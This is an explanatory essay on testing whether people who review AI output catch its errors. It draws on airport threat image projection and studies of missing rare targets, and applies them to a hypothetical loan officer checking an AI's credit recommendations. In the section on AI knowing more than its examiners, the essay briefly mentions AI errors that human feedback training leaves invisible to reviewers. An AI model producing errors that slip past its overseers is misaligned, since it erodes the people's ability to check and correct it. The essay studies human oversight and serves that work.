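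Airport screeners see too few real bombs to be judged by how many they find. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know in advance which X-rays the software has altered. When the screener reports the weapon, the system displays a message that it was fictitious. The system also records the percentage of added weapons that each screener finds.

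At many airports, EU regulation requires screeners whose performance falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test on X-ray images before they can resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). This is much stricter than the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which set no test.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88 percent of the fictitious weapons. But some of the weapons may have been too easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 altered images, 34 percent of the images were judged to show a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such problems were far more common when the software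 had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray than inside a bag.

Screeners might then learn to look for bad editing, and their scores would rise without them getting better at finding real weapons. Inserted AI errors could have the same weakness if, for example, a manager writes them in a slightly different style from the AI's. The bank could ask a few officers to guess which recommendations it had inserted. If they can tell without checking the facts, the test needs more realistic errors.

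The recorded score also counts only the weapons that screeners find, not their false alarms. False alarms at the checkpoint cause visible delays because each flagged bag goes to a secondary search, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains. A loan officer who refuses too many applicants may cause no such delay.

### People miss more when there is less to find

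Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among other objects in pictures a little like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

WBUR (2011) gives a version with luggage, based on Wolfe's experiments. A typical participant misses about four of 20 bags with weapons in a stack of 40, but eight or nine of the same 20 in a stack of 1,000.

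Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people searching pictures for a rare tool often noticed it but had already pressed the wrong key. They let half of their 20 participants correct the previous answer. When 2 percent of the pictures contained a tool, participants who could not correct their answers missed 31 percent of the tools, compared with 10 percent for those who could. Among those who could, misses did not rise significantly as tools became rarer. The researchers had also warned everyone to resist answering "absent" automatically, but the warning evidently wasn't enough without the correction key.

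That is a good argument for an undo button. It explains less about slower work, since participants averaged under three seconds per picture, while Fleck and Mitroff say a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on each scan.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues later found that trained professionals miss rare targets too. They gave screeners five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. Screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

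Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested experts who read mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the experts missed 30 percent of cancers among their normal clinical cases, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* warns against treating the 30 percent as the hospital's overall performance, because the researchers had specially chosen the cancers.

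Pooled results from many experiments support the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The shift toward answering "absent" may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, in contrast, found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

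### Testing people whose AI is seldom wrong

If the same thing happens when people check AI output, a test in which half of the recommendations are wrong will overstate the share of errors Jonas catches at work. With the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, he would catch 93 percent of errors in the test but 70 percent in his job. Those rates come from people searching for tools in pictures, and nobody in these experiments was checking an AI's reasoning, so they illustrate the risk but can't be used to estimate its size.

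A tester could make errors as rare in the test as they are at work, but the test would then take a long time. If the bank inserted errors into 1 percent of recommendations, it would need 1,400 recommendations to include 14 errors and 5,900 to include 59. At 40 recommendations a day, the first test would take seven weeks and the second about seven months.

Particular kinds of error are rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Jonas might be alert to double-counted debts, which he sees every month, and still miss a currency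 mix-up that happens once a year.

Inserting errors also changes how well people catch them, because it makes errors more common, and this can be useful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 ordinary ones, and showing students where the T had been, helped them find more Ts in the ordinary displays without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit was mostly limited to the one that appeared often in the extra displays.

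Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having each scan read twice.

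A bank that inserts errors for one month and then stops may therefore see its officers' catch rate fall again. It would do better to keep inserting a few errors of different kinds all year. Feedback needs care, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in experiments where people were told after every answer whether they were right. When almost every message confirms that nothing was wrong, people learn to expect no errors. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only after the extra displays, and the bank could likewise tell Jonas about inserted errors without confirming every correct approval.

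### What other tests of understanding miss

Inserting errors is slow and expensive, and examiners have cheaper ways to test understanding.

| Test | What Jonas would have to do | What he could pass without |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system's output | Say which of ten new applicants the system will refuse | Knowing whether those refusals are right |
| Explaining the answer unaided | Tell a colleague why the system refused Marta, with the screen off | Checking whether she really repays €950 a month |
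| Saying what would overturn it | Name the facts that would reverse the refusal, and where to find them | Looking for those facts on a busy afternoon |
| Catching inserted errors | Stop the wrong recommendations in his queue | Being able to explain them, or to catch errors of other kinds |

Prediction is most useful to someone who needs to know when the system will fail. An engineer who can predict that it will count a refinanced loan twice has found a fault. But Jonas could learn to predict the resulting refusals and mistake them for good lending decisions.

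Asking someone to explain a subject without help quickly reveals if they remember nothing, but the test depends heavily on the listener. A colleague who has read the same AI explanation will probably find Jonas's version convincing because it matches what they read.

Asking what would overturn the answer takes only a few minutes and comes closest to a test of error detection. If Jonas replies "a lower debt figure, so I'd check the credit file for closed loans", he at least knows what to do. The inserted errors then test whether he does it. Catching them doesn't show that he understands lending, because he could find every duplicate by comparing two totals, as a simple program could. But catching duplicates may be all the bank needs from the person whose job is to stop them.

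### When the AI knows more than its examiners

A bank can test a reviewer by inserting a double-counted loan because its managers know what one looks like. But if an AI system knows more about a subject than anyone who could set the test, examiners can insert only the errors they are able to recognise. A reviewer might catch all of those and still miss the most important errors.

This already happened on a small scale in Dong and colleagues' experiment. One video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, although cells copy it beforehand. The AI system pointed out the mistake, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If the AI had made the same mistake, they probably would not have noticed it or thought of planting it in a test. The researchers also left out planted errors that participants could recognise only with knowledge from outside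 the video. This made the test fair to the participants, but it excluded the errors this objection is about.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect the problem to get worse when AI systems do research. Their errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for. And training on human feedback favours errors that human judges can't see.

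A high score could be badly misleading if the test includes only errors that the examiners can recognise. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of those errors and none of the others. If the others make up 30 percent of the system's errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is about 67 percent, and no test built by those examiners would reveal it.

One partial solution is to collect real errors that were discovered later. When a court, an auditor or a customer finds that an accepted answer was wrong, the examiner can use it in a future test, along with its original explanation. These errors have already fooled somebody, so they are probably harder to catch than any a manager would invent. But the collection will omit errors that nobody has discovered, and many of those it includes will come from older versions of the system.

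Another approach is to use questions whose answers become known later. An AI system might predict which borrowers will fall behind on their repayments this year. Jonas accepts or rejects each prediction now, and the bank scores him in twelve months. Nobody at the bank has to know more than the AI to do this. However, the bank needs many cases, because a borrower with a 10 percent risk will sometimes default and one surprising outcome doesn't prove that a prediction was bad. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a few of them at random. And a prediction can come true even though the explanation for it was wrong.

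The third is to test novices on questions that experts can settle. As in the exam experiment, this can show which procedures help people catch errors made by a system that knows more than they do. It takes extrapolation to conclude that the same procedures would work for experts facing an AI that knows more than any person, because the test includes only errors that some human can recognise.

Later outcomes, where they exist, are the best of these answers because they don't depend on an examiner's knowledge. For a long-term prediction or a theoretical claim, they may never arrive soon enough. The objection therefore limits what passing the test can prove. It is a much weaker reason to discount a failure, because a reviewer who misses many errors that the examiners can recognise is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones.

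### After a failed test

What to do next depends on why the person failed, which the simpler tests can help show. If Jonas missed the duplicated debts and can't say what would overturn a refusal, he needs training and then a new test with different errors, like the one screeners must pass before they return to work. If he knows exactly what to check but has only 40 seconds per case, more training won't help, and the bank should give him more time.

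Some people will fail the test even with training and time. The bank can then narrow the role to what they do well. A program could compare every debt with the credit file, while Jonas deals with applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form. He would no longer sign for the debt figures.

If nobody can pass the test, the rule should no longer be presented as relying on a person's understanding. The bank could say that a computer makes the decision, publish how often an independent audit finds its decisions wrong, and send each applicant the figures the computer used. Marta could then use the GDPR's rights for automated decisions without a dispute over Jonas's role, and she could point out the wrong debt figure herself.
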